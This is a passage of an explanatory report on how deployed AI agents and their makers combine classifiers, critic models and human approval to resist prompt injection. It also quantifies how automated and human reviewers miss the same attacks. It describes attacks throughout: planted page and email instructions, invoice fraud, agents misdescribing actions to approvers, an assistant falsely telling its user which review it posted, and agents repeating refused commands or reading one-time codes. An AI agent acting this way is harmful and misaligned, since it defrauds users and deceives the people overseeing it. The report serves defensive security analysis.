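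## How do deployed products combine these defences?

A company that buys an agent instead of building one gets the combination of defences the agent's maker chose. Google describes this combination in some detail for its Chrome browser agent and for a tool that automates office work, while OpenAI describes some of ChatGPT's defences. All three products ask a person before taking certain steps, but they ask about different things.

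### A purchase in Chrome

Chrome's agent, auto browse, clicks and types on websites for the user. Suppose someone asks it to buy a T-shirt, and a customer review on the shop's page contains planted instructions. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user first reads the agent's plan and clicks to start the task. At that point the agent hasn't seen the review.

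*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Chrome checks the websites its agent proposes. A gating function that has no access to web content determines whether the site is relevant to the task. Ordinary software also rejects any address the model has written itself, unless the address is known to be public, because an address can carry private data. If the site is on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, Chrome asks the user before the agent opens it.

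In the full design, Chrome withholds from the model parts of a page that come from unrelated sites, such as a framed advertisement. The first release tracked only the sites where the agent may click and type. Neither version would remove the review if the shop hosts it on its own page. A classifier checks every page for planted instructions while the model reads it, and blocks actions based on content it flags. Google has also trained the model on known attacks.

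If the model follows the review anyway, its proposed action goes to a separate model called the User Alignment Critic, which can veto the action if it doesn't serve the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, so text on the page can't reach it directly. When it vetoes an action, it sends feedback to the first model, and after repeated failures the agent can return control to the user.

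Claude Code's classifier has a similar restriction and blind spot. The critic can easily catch the agent if a review tells it to open the user's bank account. But it might miss a review that steers the agent to a more expensive shirt from a particular seller, because adding that shirt to the basket still looks like shopping for a shirt. Parker doesn't list what the metadata contains, so it is hard to judge how many such cases the critic would catch.

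WebMCP lets a website offer its functions to agents as tools, and the website writes the tools' names and descriptions. Chrome's guidance includes a warning that this text can contain planted instructions, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*. If the metadata given to the critic included this text, an attacker could use it to pass instructions to the critic.

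The agent also needs the user's permission before Google's password manager signs in to the shop, and the model never receives the password. At the checkout, the agent may ask the user to take over and complete the payment.

### Taking over instead of approving

According to Google's help page, its Chrome agent may leave the user to complete financial transactions, accept terms of service and create accounts. It aims to ask for confirmation before sending messages, changing the user's data, submitting forms or scheduling events itself. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* reported only that the agent would ask for confirmation before completing a purchase.

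Taking over gives better protection against a misleading request. The user sees the price and delivery address on the shop's own checkout page, even if the agent's summary left them out. But the agent has already chosen the shop and filled the basket. In the payment case, an officer who took over at the bank's website would see the account number about to receive the money, but the page wouldn't show that the agent had copied it from an email.

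The protection also depends on the agent stopping in time. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) tells business customers that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. But Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause", and the help page lists completing a purchase without permission as one of the agent's possible mistakes.

It is safer to rely on the more cautious wording. A fixed list can identify a bank's website, and the password manager can always ask the user before it signs in. But a model has to judge whether a button on an unfamiliar page places an order or deletes a record, and it will sometimes be wrong.

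### When the user is away

Gemini Spark, another Google agent, can use auto browse for the parts of a task that need the web. It asks for confirmation before each of these tasks. When it works in the user's own browser, it can reach any site the user is signed in to, and the computer has to stay on. If the computer becomes unavailable, Spark may continue in a remote browser.

The remote browser stops at certain stages, such as a login prompt, and waits for the user to take over. This should keep an unattended agent out of most accounts it isn't already signed in to. Google's help page doesn't explain what happens if the user doesn't answer a confirmation request.

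It does explain that clicking Stop in Chrome's side panel stops the browsing but doesn't cancel the task. Gemini then works out how to continue, and may move to the remote browser, use a different tool or give up. To cancel the task, the user has to use Spark itself. Someone who clicks Stop because the agent is doing something alarming probably expects the task to end, and a safer design would end it.

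### An email from an automated office flow

Quinney (2026), in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio*, describes a tool with which employees automate routine work. They build "flows", sequences of steps that can use Google's Gemini models. Suppose a flow reads customers' emails and sends replies, and one email contains instructions to include figures from a confidential file. The flow meets these checks:

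1. Classifiers look for planted instructions. One of them follows the prompt, the fetched material and the output through the whole run, and halts the flow if the material seems to have redirected it.
2. The flow has its own credential, limited to the permissions its steps need. If it handles only email, it can't open the company's files.
3. If the flow does have access to files, an administrator's rule can stop Gemini from using those labelled "Financial", for example.
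4. Before the flow sends the reply, another rule can consider what data it has used and who will see the result. The rule lets the email go, asks the flow's owner or blocks it.
5. An administrator can also require the owner's approval for emails to anyone outside the company. The request appears on a separate page in Studio.

The second and third checks are hard limits, but the limited credential protects less than it might seem. A flow with access only to email can still read messages from strangers, search its owner's mailbox and send messages, which are the three properties Meta advises against combining. If the owner is a finance officer, the mailbox may contain much of what a thief wants.

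The last two checks therefore matter a great deal for such a flow, but both depend on how the company configures Studio. Quinney describes the built-in defences, including user confirmation, as secure by default, but does not say whether the approval setting for outside emails is on by default. Administrators can also pause every flow at once or withdraw a single permission from one flow.

### What Gemini removes and what it asks

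Gemini also handles requests that users make directly in Gmail and Docs. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists five layers of defence for these products. Classifiers remove malicious content, and the model's input includes reminders to keep to the user's task. Software removes suspicious links and does not display images from outside addresses. Gemini asks the user before taking certain risky actions, and notifies the user when a defence has blocked something.

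In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events. Gemini shows the three events it found and waits for confirmation. This confirmation request is useful because the user can compare the list with what they meant.

The user has less control over content that the classifiers remove. If all the emails or documents look suspicious, Gemini may give no answer. If only some do, Gemini leaves those out and displays the notice "Some content was excluded for security reasons". A user who thinks this is a mistake can send feedback, but Google's help pages mention no way to overrule the block. This seems reasonable for a summary, since the user can still open the email, but it could cause trouble if an officer relied on Gemini for a complete list of invoices and one was missing.

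Gemini Agent, a separate feature, lets users approve several tasks at once. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* tells users to review each task and tap Confirm or Decline, but it also describes a "Confirm all" button. A user who taps it can approve a harmful task without giving it any more attention than the harmless ones around it.

Some tasks may give the user almost nothing to approve. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a user asking Gemini why an electric bill came to $389. Gemini browses and runs code on an isolated virtual machine. Classifiers scan the emails, bills and web pages before the planning model sees them, and fixed rules limit which outside addresses Gemini can contact. When Gemini writes a program to analyse the bills, the Policy Guardian component uses fixed rules and a language model to inspect the program before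 it runs. The Action Safety Agent evaluates actions and should prompt the user before high-impact ones.

Gemini finds that a heat pump has been running at peak prices and tells the user, without changing anything. There may be no point in the task where it has to ask a person, except perhaps to log in. But Gemini has read private bills and unfamiliar web pages in the same session, so only the automatic checks can stop text planted in those pages from making it leak the bills.

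### Data that leaves ChatGPT

OpenAI analyses attacks on ChatGPT in terms of sources and sinks. A source, such as an email, lets an attacker influence the agent. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as opening a link.

Outside researchers reported one such attack in 2025. An email posed as a follow-up about a company restructuring and claimed that the user's assistant was authorised to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. The attack succeeded in half of the tests with one user request. OpenAI says ChatGPT's safety training makes it refuse in most of the attacks OpenAI knows of.

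For the remaining cases, OpenAI built a check called Safe Url, which detects when something ChatGPT learned in the conversation is about to go to a third party. It either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI doesn't explain how the system chooses between the two.

Showing the data is a good choice because most people can recognise a colleague's home address but can't judge a long web link. But a user who believed the restructuring email might expect the transfer and approve it.

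### The three products compared

"Not stated" marks points that the makers' documents described above leave open.

| | Chrome auto browse | Workspace Studio | ChatGPT with Safe Url |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a request | The start of a task, a listed sensitive site, a password, or an action the agent recognises as consequential | An administrator's setting or data rule | Information from the conversation about to reach a third party |
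| Who writes its text | The agent drafts the plan; for other requests, not stated. At a takeover, the user sees the website itself | Not stated | It includes the data itself; who writes the rest is not stated |
| Can the person overrule a block? | Not stated, but the user can take over and do the step by hand | The owner can approve actions that a rule refers to them, but a rule can also block an action entirely | Not stated |
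| What the product refuses outright | Tasks it recognises as prohibited, and sites it considers unrelated to the task | Protected files and anything outside the flow's permissions | Some transfers of data; the criteria are not stated |
| What happens when nobody is present | With Spark, work can continue remotely until a step needs the user | An action that needs approval waits; any time limit is not stated | Not stated |

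The most important unanswered question for security is who writes the text that approvers see, as Kodathala and colleagues showed with simulated approvers. A buyer would need to know whether Studio's approval page shows the recipient and the full email, or a description written by the flow.

Studio and Safe Url also focus on outgoing information, but the fraud in the payment case depends on false information coming in. Suppose a Studio flow reads the supplier's email and sends the finance officer a note with the "updated" account number. The note stays inside the company, so a rule about outside recipients would not hold it for approval. Nothing would trigger Safe Url either, since no information goes to a third party. Chrome would probably involve the officer when the payment came up, but the officer would already have read the note.

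### What the makers have measured

To compare these products, a buyer would want to know how often each asks for confirmation when it should, and how often attacks succeed with and without its safeguards. Parker and Quinney publish neither figure. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that Google runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with a defence switched on and then off. These tests should produce the second of these figures, but Gavish reports only that training has reduced the success rate of attacks.

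Google can test Chrome in a similar way. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a closed copy of the web with thousands of simulated sites. The agent sees a site's normal address while software supplies the copy, so that the agent is less likely to suspect a test and behave differently.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's work on making Gemini harder to mislead. SecurityWeek reports that in one email test, an attack that repeatedly rewrote itself and kept the most promising versions succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Google has since replaced both models. These figures cover only the models' own resistance, so they don't show how many of the successful attacks a classifier or a confirmation request would have stopped.

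Outside researchers have tested complete products, but without producing attack success rates. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that in August 2026 the security firm Zenity showed it could mislead the agents in five browsers with text in places such as emails and calendar invitations. Chrome did best. The researchers couldn't get its agent to access the user's local files and had trouble directing it to a malicious site, but they did get it to delete rented cloud servers, which looks like an action Google would want a person to confirm.

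Google was the only one of the five makers to fix every flaw Zenity reported. SC Media also reports that OpenAI is retiring its Atlas browser, which used Safe Url.

A confirmation should require something the agent can't reach. Zenity also found that the agent in Anthropic's browser extension could log in to accounts protected by a second factor, because it could read the inbox where the one-time codes arrived.

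### How much Google relies on the person

In Chrome, the user confirms a purchase immediately before it is made, after all the automatic checks, so nothing in the browser can stop the purchase if the user wrongly approves it. Google describes the user's role differently across documents. In 2025 it listed user confirmation as the fourth of five layers. Quinney calls user participation a critical third layer. Gavish classes confirmation as a deterministic defence, alongside fixed rules about links and combinations of tools.

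Gavish's description fits the trigger better than the decision, which still depends on how carefully the user reads the request.

Chrome's help page places the most responsibility on the user. It calls the user's monitoring the most important protection against risk and says the safeguards aren't intended to replace it. It also makes the user responsible for the agent's mistakes, including unexpected purchases.

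People are unlikely to watch as closely as this requires. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work, and agents are useful largely because people don't have to watch them. Google also offers a remote browser that keeps working after the user closes their computer. For a task with serious consequences, a company would do better to rely on the agent handing payments over to a person and on limits set at the bank.

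Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* guidance for software developers warns that when every action needs approval, the main risk is that overly trusting users approve malicious or destructive actions without checking. It therefore recommends giving each agent only the permissions it needs and preparing to recover data.

### What public guidance asks for

OWASP treats the human approver as both a defence and a target. Its list of ten risks for AI agents, summarised in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, includes the exploitation of human trust in agents. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* paraphrases this risk as attackers using deception, emotional manipulation or false explanations to get unsafe or fraudulent actions approved.

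PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* uses the example of invoice fraud through an AI assistant. It lists defences including explicit human confirmation, records that nobody can alter, information about where content came from, and screens that make high-impact actions look different. It also recommends checking whether the agent has departed from its plan. PointGuard sells products for these purposes, but the list makes sense, because the other measures give the person confirming an action other information to check the agent's account against.

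The US standards agency NIST is less specific about attackers. Its *Generative AI Profile* (2024) lists over-reliance and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the risks of working with AI. This treats the person as a check that can fail rather than as someone an attacker tries to deceive.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly treats the human overseer mainly as a defence, with automation bias as a known weakness. It requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 15 covers deliberate attacks on the system, but neither article describes an attacker who uses the system to mislead its overseer.

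A strict reading of Article 14 could still improve approval requests, because a person can hardly oversee an agent effectively through a screen the agent can falsify. The Stop button in Chrome's side panel would also be hard to justify in a high-risk system if the agent could keep acting elsewhere after someone pressed it.

The duty covers only high-risk uses. These include recruitment, so the duty could apply to an agent that ranks job applicants, such as the one misled by a hidden sentence in a CV. An assistant that only pays suppliers would normally fall outside it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

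## How much protection do the layers give together?

Article 14 requires that people be able to reverse a high-risk system's output. If a company applied the same idea to an automated reviewer, the finance officer could release a payment that the reviewer had refused. Whether that is wise depends on how well the officer and the reviewer each judge such cases. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, a tester and the action classifier separately judged each dangerous command, so its figures are useful here.

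### Who has the last word

Anthropic reports that the testers blocked 143 commands and the classifier blocked 937. It also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. So both blocked 137 commands, and both allowed the rest.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
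| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The protection that the two reviewers give together depends on how the company combines their decisions. If a command runs only when both reviewers allow it, the pair stops 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, which is six more than the classifier stops alone. If the person can overrule the classifier and behaves as the testers did, the person overrules 800 of the classifier's 937 refusals, and the pair stops 137 commands, or 13.0%.

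In Claude Code, the person decides after three refusals in a row. A compromised agent could repeat a refused command to reach that point, and if the person behaved like the testers, the result would again be close to 13.0%. Someone who sees requests return after three refusals has reason to be suspicious, but Anthropic publishes no figures on what users do then.

### Would a warning make people more careful?

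The testers didn't know what the classifier had decided. A person who knows that the classifier has refused a command may examine it more carefully. If people reject a fraction *r* of the dangerous commands that the classifier flags and release the rest, the classifier and the people together stop 0.89 × *r* of all dangerous commands.

| Share of flagged dangerous commands the person rejects | Share of all dangerous commands stopped |
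|---|---|
| 14.6% (the testers) | 13.0% |
| 25% | 22.2% |
| 50% | 44.5% |
| 75% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 80.1% |
| 100% | 89.0% |

Even a person with perfect judgment can't stop more attacks than the classifier does alone, because they never see the dangerous commands it allows. The benefit of letting people overrule the classifier is that they can release harmless actions it refused by mistake.

There is a little evidence on whether people take more care with requests that a model has picked out. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. One group decided on all 18 actions. For another group, a model let eight actions through and referred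 the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached.

People who saw every request approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions, compared with 46.1% for people who saw only the ten selected requests, most of which they should have rejected. The second group spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 for the first, but this didn't lead them to reject more. Yan didn't formally test the difference between the two groups, and it could easily be chance.

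The experiment had no attacker, and some of the overreach looked helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which more than 80% of both groups allowed. The requests also used the same wording in both groups, so a prominent warning might have worked better, as the interrupting alert did in HAT-Lab. Still, if people rejected flagged commands as often as the second group rejected overreach, the classifier and the people together would stop about 48% of dangerous commands, far fewer than the classifier would stop alone.

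A company can let people correct false alarms without giving them a general power to overrule the system that raises them. OpenAI's Codex, for example, sends an action that a person has approved back to its reviewer.

### Why layers miss the same attacks

The classifier missed 11.0% of the commands and the testers missed 86.4%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss 0.110 × 0.864, or 9.5%, of the commands, so the testers would reduce the classifier's misses by 1.5 percentage points. Both missed 10.4%, so the testers reduced them by 0.6 points, less than half the expected reduction.

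For two reviewers with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, the general formula is

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes and equals zero if the mistakes are unrelated. In Anthropic's data ρ is only 0.09, yet this removes about 60% of what the testers would otherwise have added. They blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught but 5.2% of those it missed. A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred if the commands were all different, though Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used.

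Multiplying two reviewers' miss rates from separate tests tends to overstate the protection they give together, because cases that are hard for one are often hard for the other. A command that plainly deletes a whole disk is easy for both to catch, while a command with a hidden effect is hard for both. So the attacks that get past the first reviewer include a larger share of hard cases than the attacks it received.

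A deliberate attacker makes this worse by looking for the hard cases. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of attack, and a classifier misses 1% of each of the first nine kinds and all of the tenth. Its average miss rate is 10.9%, close to the measured figure. An attacker who discovers the tenth kind will use nothing else, so the classifier will give no protection, and the system will depend on whether the person is better at catching that kind.

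When layers fail together, it is often because they rely on the same information. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models from nine vendors act as approvers. For the email with a hidden blind copy, all 15 approved the request when they read the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they read the screen that ASU generated. Adding 14 reviewers to the first would not have helped if they all read the agent's description. Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% with the agent's description and 98% with the generated screen.

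Using different models for different reviewers can help when the information they receive is sound. *CyberDual* (2026) tests AI agents that hide flaws in software changes against AI agents that review the changes. It proposes alerting developers when a new attacker succeeds too often against a deployed reviewer, and says they should then consider adding a second reviewer from another vendor. Two reviewers built on one model are likely to miss the same flaws, and an attacker can practise on that model in private.

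Anthropic claims that the protection from its text probe and its classifier compounds, since the classifier never reads the planted text. This removes one cause of shared failure, but both layers can still miss the same attack. For example, an invoice with a false account number contains no instructions for the probe to find, and the resulting payment looks to the classifier like the one the user asked for. Anthropic gives no figures on how often both layers fail together.

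Adding more detectors of the same sort has worked poorly so far. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past the model and every detector they tested, even with several detectors combined.

### Where a person adds something

A layer can also add no protection because another layer already stops the same attacks. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated combinations of fixed rules, detectors and human approval. The strictest fixed rules allowed only the actions that the user's task required. When the model was fully compromised, attacks still succeeded in 23.1% of runs under these rules, but none caused severe harm. The successful attacks used permitted actions to deliver malicious content, such as a false report or an email containing a phishing link.

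Adding human approval for severe actions changed none of the attack results, because the rules had already blocked every severe action. Adding detectors didn't lower the 23.1% attack success rate either, and the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 98% to 93%. But when a person also reviewed less serious actions after the agent had read untrusted material, attack success fell to 8.7%. This required a little over one approval request for every two harmless tasks.

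Aljumaily and colleagues found that, without fixed rules, a compromised model that kept asking a human reviewer eventually got a severe action approved in every run. It still succeeded in 92.6% of runs when they assumed a reviewer who never tired and was never worn down by repetition. An automatic refusal after a set number of requests restored a limit on the harm.

These results about people come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions. The simulated reviewer starts by catching 90% of violations, more than six times the rate of Anthropic's testers, so the drop to 8.7% is probably too optimistic. The result about severe actions doesn't depend on how good the reviewer is, because the rules had already blocked all of them. It makes sense to save the officer's attention for cases the rules can't settle, such as whether a supplier has really changed banks.

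### How rarity changes the person's job

An automated filter can also help by raising the share of dangerous actions among those a person reviews. Suppose again that ten of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. If the filter has the 89% catch rate from the tester study and a 0.4% false alarm rate, it flags about 49 actions. A person who reviews only those will find that 18% are dangerous, compared with 0.1% for a person who reviews everything.

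The 0.4% comes from Anthropic's March test, which used different actions and an older model. Nobody has published both rates for the same actions, so the 18% is only a rough guide.

If a fraction *p* of actions is dangerous, *c* is the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the dangerous share of flagged actions is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the share of flagged actions that are dangerous falls to about 2%. If one in 100,000 is dangerous, the share is about 0.2%, and the person is again rejecting only one request in several hundred. A person who learns that nearly all flagged actions are false alarms will tend to release them. Where attacks are very rare, lowering the false alarm rate may help the person more than raising the catch rate.

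Having the person review every action is a poor alternative. In the tester study, people caught six dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about one for every 175 dangerous commands. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a person would have to review roughly 175,000 actions to catch one that the classifier missed. They would probably do worse in practice, since the testers' catch rate had fallen to about 5% after 50 prompts.

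Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how sending more requests to a human reviewer can reduce safety. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. In a set of 125 actions, the system let the fewest dangerous ones through when it sent 64% of all actions to the reviewer. It then let through 42% of the dangerous actions, compared with 57% when it sent every action for review.

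An attacker can exploit the same weakness by burying a malicious action among routine ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, adding 50 routine actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100. Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed pattern of fatigue. The tester study supports the direction of the effect, but nobody seems to have measured how many requests a real approver can receive before more do harm.

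### Testing with an attacker who adapts

Most published tests cover only part of the system. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on realistic computing tasks, using 56 preset attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time according to a model judge and 15.4% according to software checks. No person approved or rejected anything. Kolluri and colleagues count requests to a person but assume that the person answers correctly. User studies include real people but use attacks set in advance. For example, Li and colleagues gave HAT-Lab's participants tasks from the same nine prepared scenarios.

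A weak defence can look strong if it is tested only against fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against attacks that they adapted to each one. In the automated attacks, a program wrote candidate texts, observed how the defence responded, and kept and rewrote the best candidates. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the papers that introduced those defences had mostly reported rates near zero. Spotlighting, which marks text by its source, let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones.

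Attacks succeeded more often when they used knowledge of the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and treats any repeated tool call as a sign of planted instructions. The automated search succeeded against it 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with it. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a public competition together beat every defence.

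Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, the detector's confidence score. A criminal emailing one company's payment assistant gets much less feedback. The 12 defences they tested were prompts, trained models and detectors, so the results don't show that trust labels or payment limits would fail in the same way. The results are still a good reason to distrust a low attack success rate measured on a fixed set of attacks, or a human approver's catch rate measured the same way.

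*AutoPI* (2026) adds that every success rate should be reported with the number of attempts. A defence with a 5% attack success rate after a thousand attempts is much stronger than one with the same rate after a single attempt.

Some human attackers have already targeted what the agent tells its user as well as what it does. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which one attack made a shopping assistant post a one-star review and tell the user that it had posted the five-star review they wanted. But the competition used a prepared message in place of a live user, so attackers had no real person to learn from.

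No published study from 2026 seems to test real approvers against an attacker who adapts to both them and the model. Yan tested people behind an automated filter but without an attacker. Kodathala and colleagues attacked the whole approval path but used simulated people and language models.

A company could run such a test in rounds. Attackers who know the whole design first try to get past the automated layers, where each attempt takes little effort. The company then mixes the attacks that get through with genuine requests and sends them to people doing their normal work. The attackers learn which requests people rejected and why, and rewrite them for the next round. Each round tests new people, because someone who has just discovered an attack will be unusually alert. An attack counts as successful only if the harmful action would have taken effect, regardless of what the agent reports.

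The genuine requests should include awkward ones, such as real changes of bank account, because an officer could get a perfect catch rate by refusing every payment. *CyberDual* includes harmless changes for a similar reason, since an AI code reviewer could otherwise win by deleting or rewriting code broadly.

The company must also decide which actions count as dangerous before it sees the results, because otherwise it can explain away its misses. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately.

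If all *n* independent attack attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% interval). To show that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, a company would need about 300 trials in which the attack fails, with people who had not seen it before. For the 720 failed attempts in Trajectory Labs' July test, the same formula gives an upper limit of 0.4%. But those attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and if repeats of a scenario mostly turn out the same way, the limit is closer to 4%.

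### Test requests in ordinary work

Testing in rounds is expensive and measures people's performance only on test days. A company can also test people by occasionally inserting dangerous requests into their ordinary work. Airport security software similarly adds a fictional weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns immediately afterwards whether they found it. This measures performance on the job, and screeners see threats often enough to keep expecting them.

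The same method suits approval requests. Suppose one real request in 100,000 is an attack, and the company adds tests so that one request in 200 is a test. The officer then sees requests that should be rejected about 500 times as often, so it makes sense to approve less readily. The benefit depends on the tests looking like real attacks, because people will learn to spot any odd format the tests share.

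Test requests also need realistic contents. The models that Kodathala and colleagues used as approvers refused 16% of the harmless requests on the generated screen. In 88 of those 103 refusals, the model objected to the researchers' placeholder text. A careful person might also refuse a test request for that reason, and the company would wrongly count the refusal as catching an attack.

Phishing simulations are a less encouraging precedent. Many companies send staff fake phishing emails and train anyone who clicks, but field trials in large organisations have generally found that this training has only small effects on later clicking. Click rates also depend on how convincing the fake email is, so a falling rate may only mean that the emails have become easier to spot. A company should therefore not expect a short lesson after each failed test to turn poor approvers into good ones.

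Approval tests may do somewhat better because the person practises one specific check on the screen they use. There is weak evidence for this in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, where programmers checked a risk that mattered in 50.0% of cases before seeing their first results and 62.9% afterwards. With only about 35 cases in each half, the difference could be chance, and the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement lasted.

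Test requests measure a team more reliably than a person. If one request in 200 were a test, an officer who handles 50 requests a week would get about 13 tests a year. If the officer caught half of them, the margin of error would be about 27 percentage points either way. For a team of 20, it would be about six points. Ranking or punishing individuals on so few tests would be unfair and could teach them to reject anything unusual.

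The company also has to make the tests safe. The payment service must refuse a test payment even if the officer approves it, and the approval must not create a standing permission. If the officer is supposed to phone the supplier, the company needs a supplier that has agreed to take part. Staff must treat every request as real, so that nobody can excuse approving a real one by saying they thought it was a test.

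### What to record

The four counts at the start of this section were available only because both reviewers judged every command. In normal operation, once one layer has made a decision, the company usually can't see what the next would have done. It can collect this information by running the classifier silently on requests that a person decides, and by showing people a sample of refused actions that stay blocked even if a person approves them.

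| What to record | What the team can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every layer's decision on the same action | What a different rule for combining them would have stopped |
| The exact action and the screen the approver saw | Whether the approver had the information needed to reject it |
| Harmless actions refused, and by which layer | How much work each layer costs |
| Earlier requests in the session and time spent on each | Whether the catch rate falls as requests build up |
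| Each overruled refusal and new standing permission | Which approvals removed later checks |
| The difficulty of each test request | Whether people improved or the tests got easier |
| The attacker's knowledge and number of attempts | How far two success rates are comparable |
| Versions of the models, rules and screen | Which results need repeating after a change |
| Harm discovered later, and how it came to light | What every layer missed |

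The last row is the hardest to complete. In the tester study, Anthropic knew that 110 commands got past both reviewers because it had planted them. A real attack that gets past every layer appears in the log as an ordinary approved action, and the company may not learn of it until a supplier asks about an unpaid invoice.
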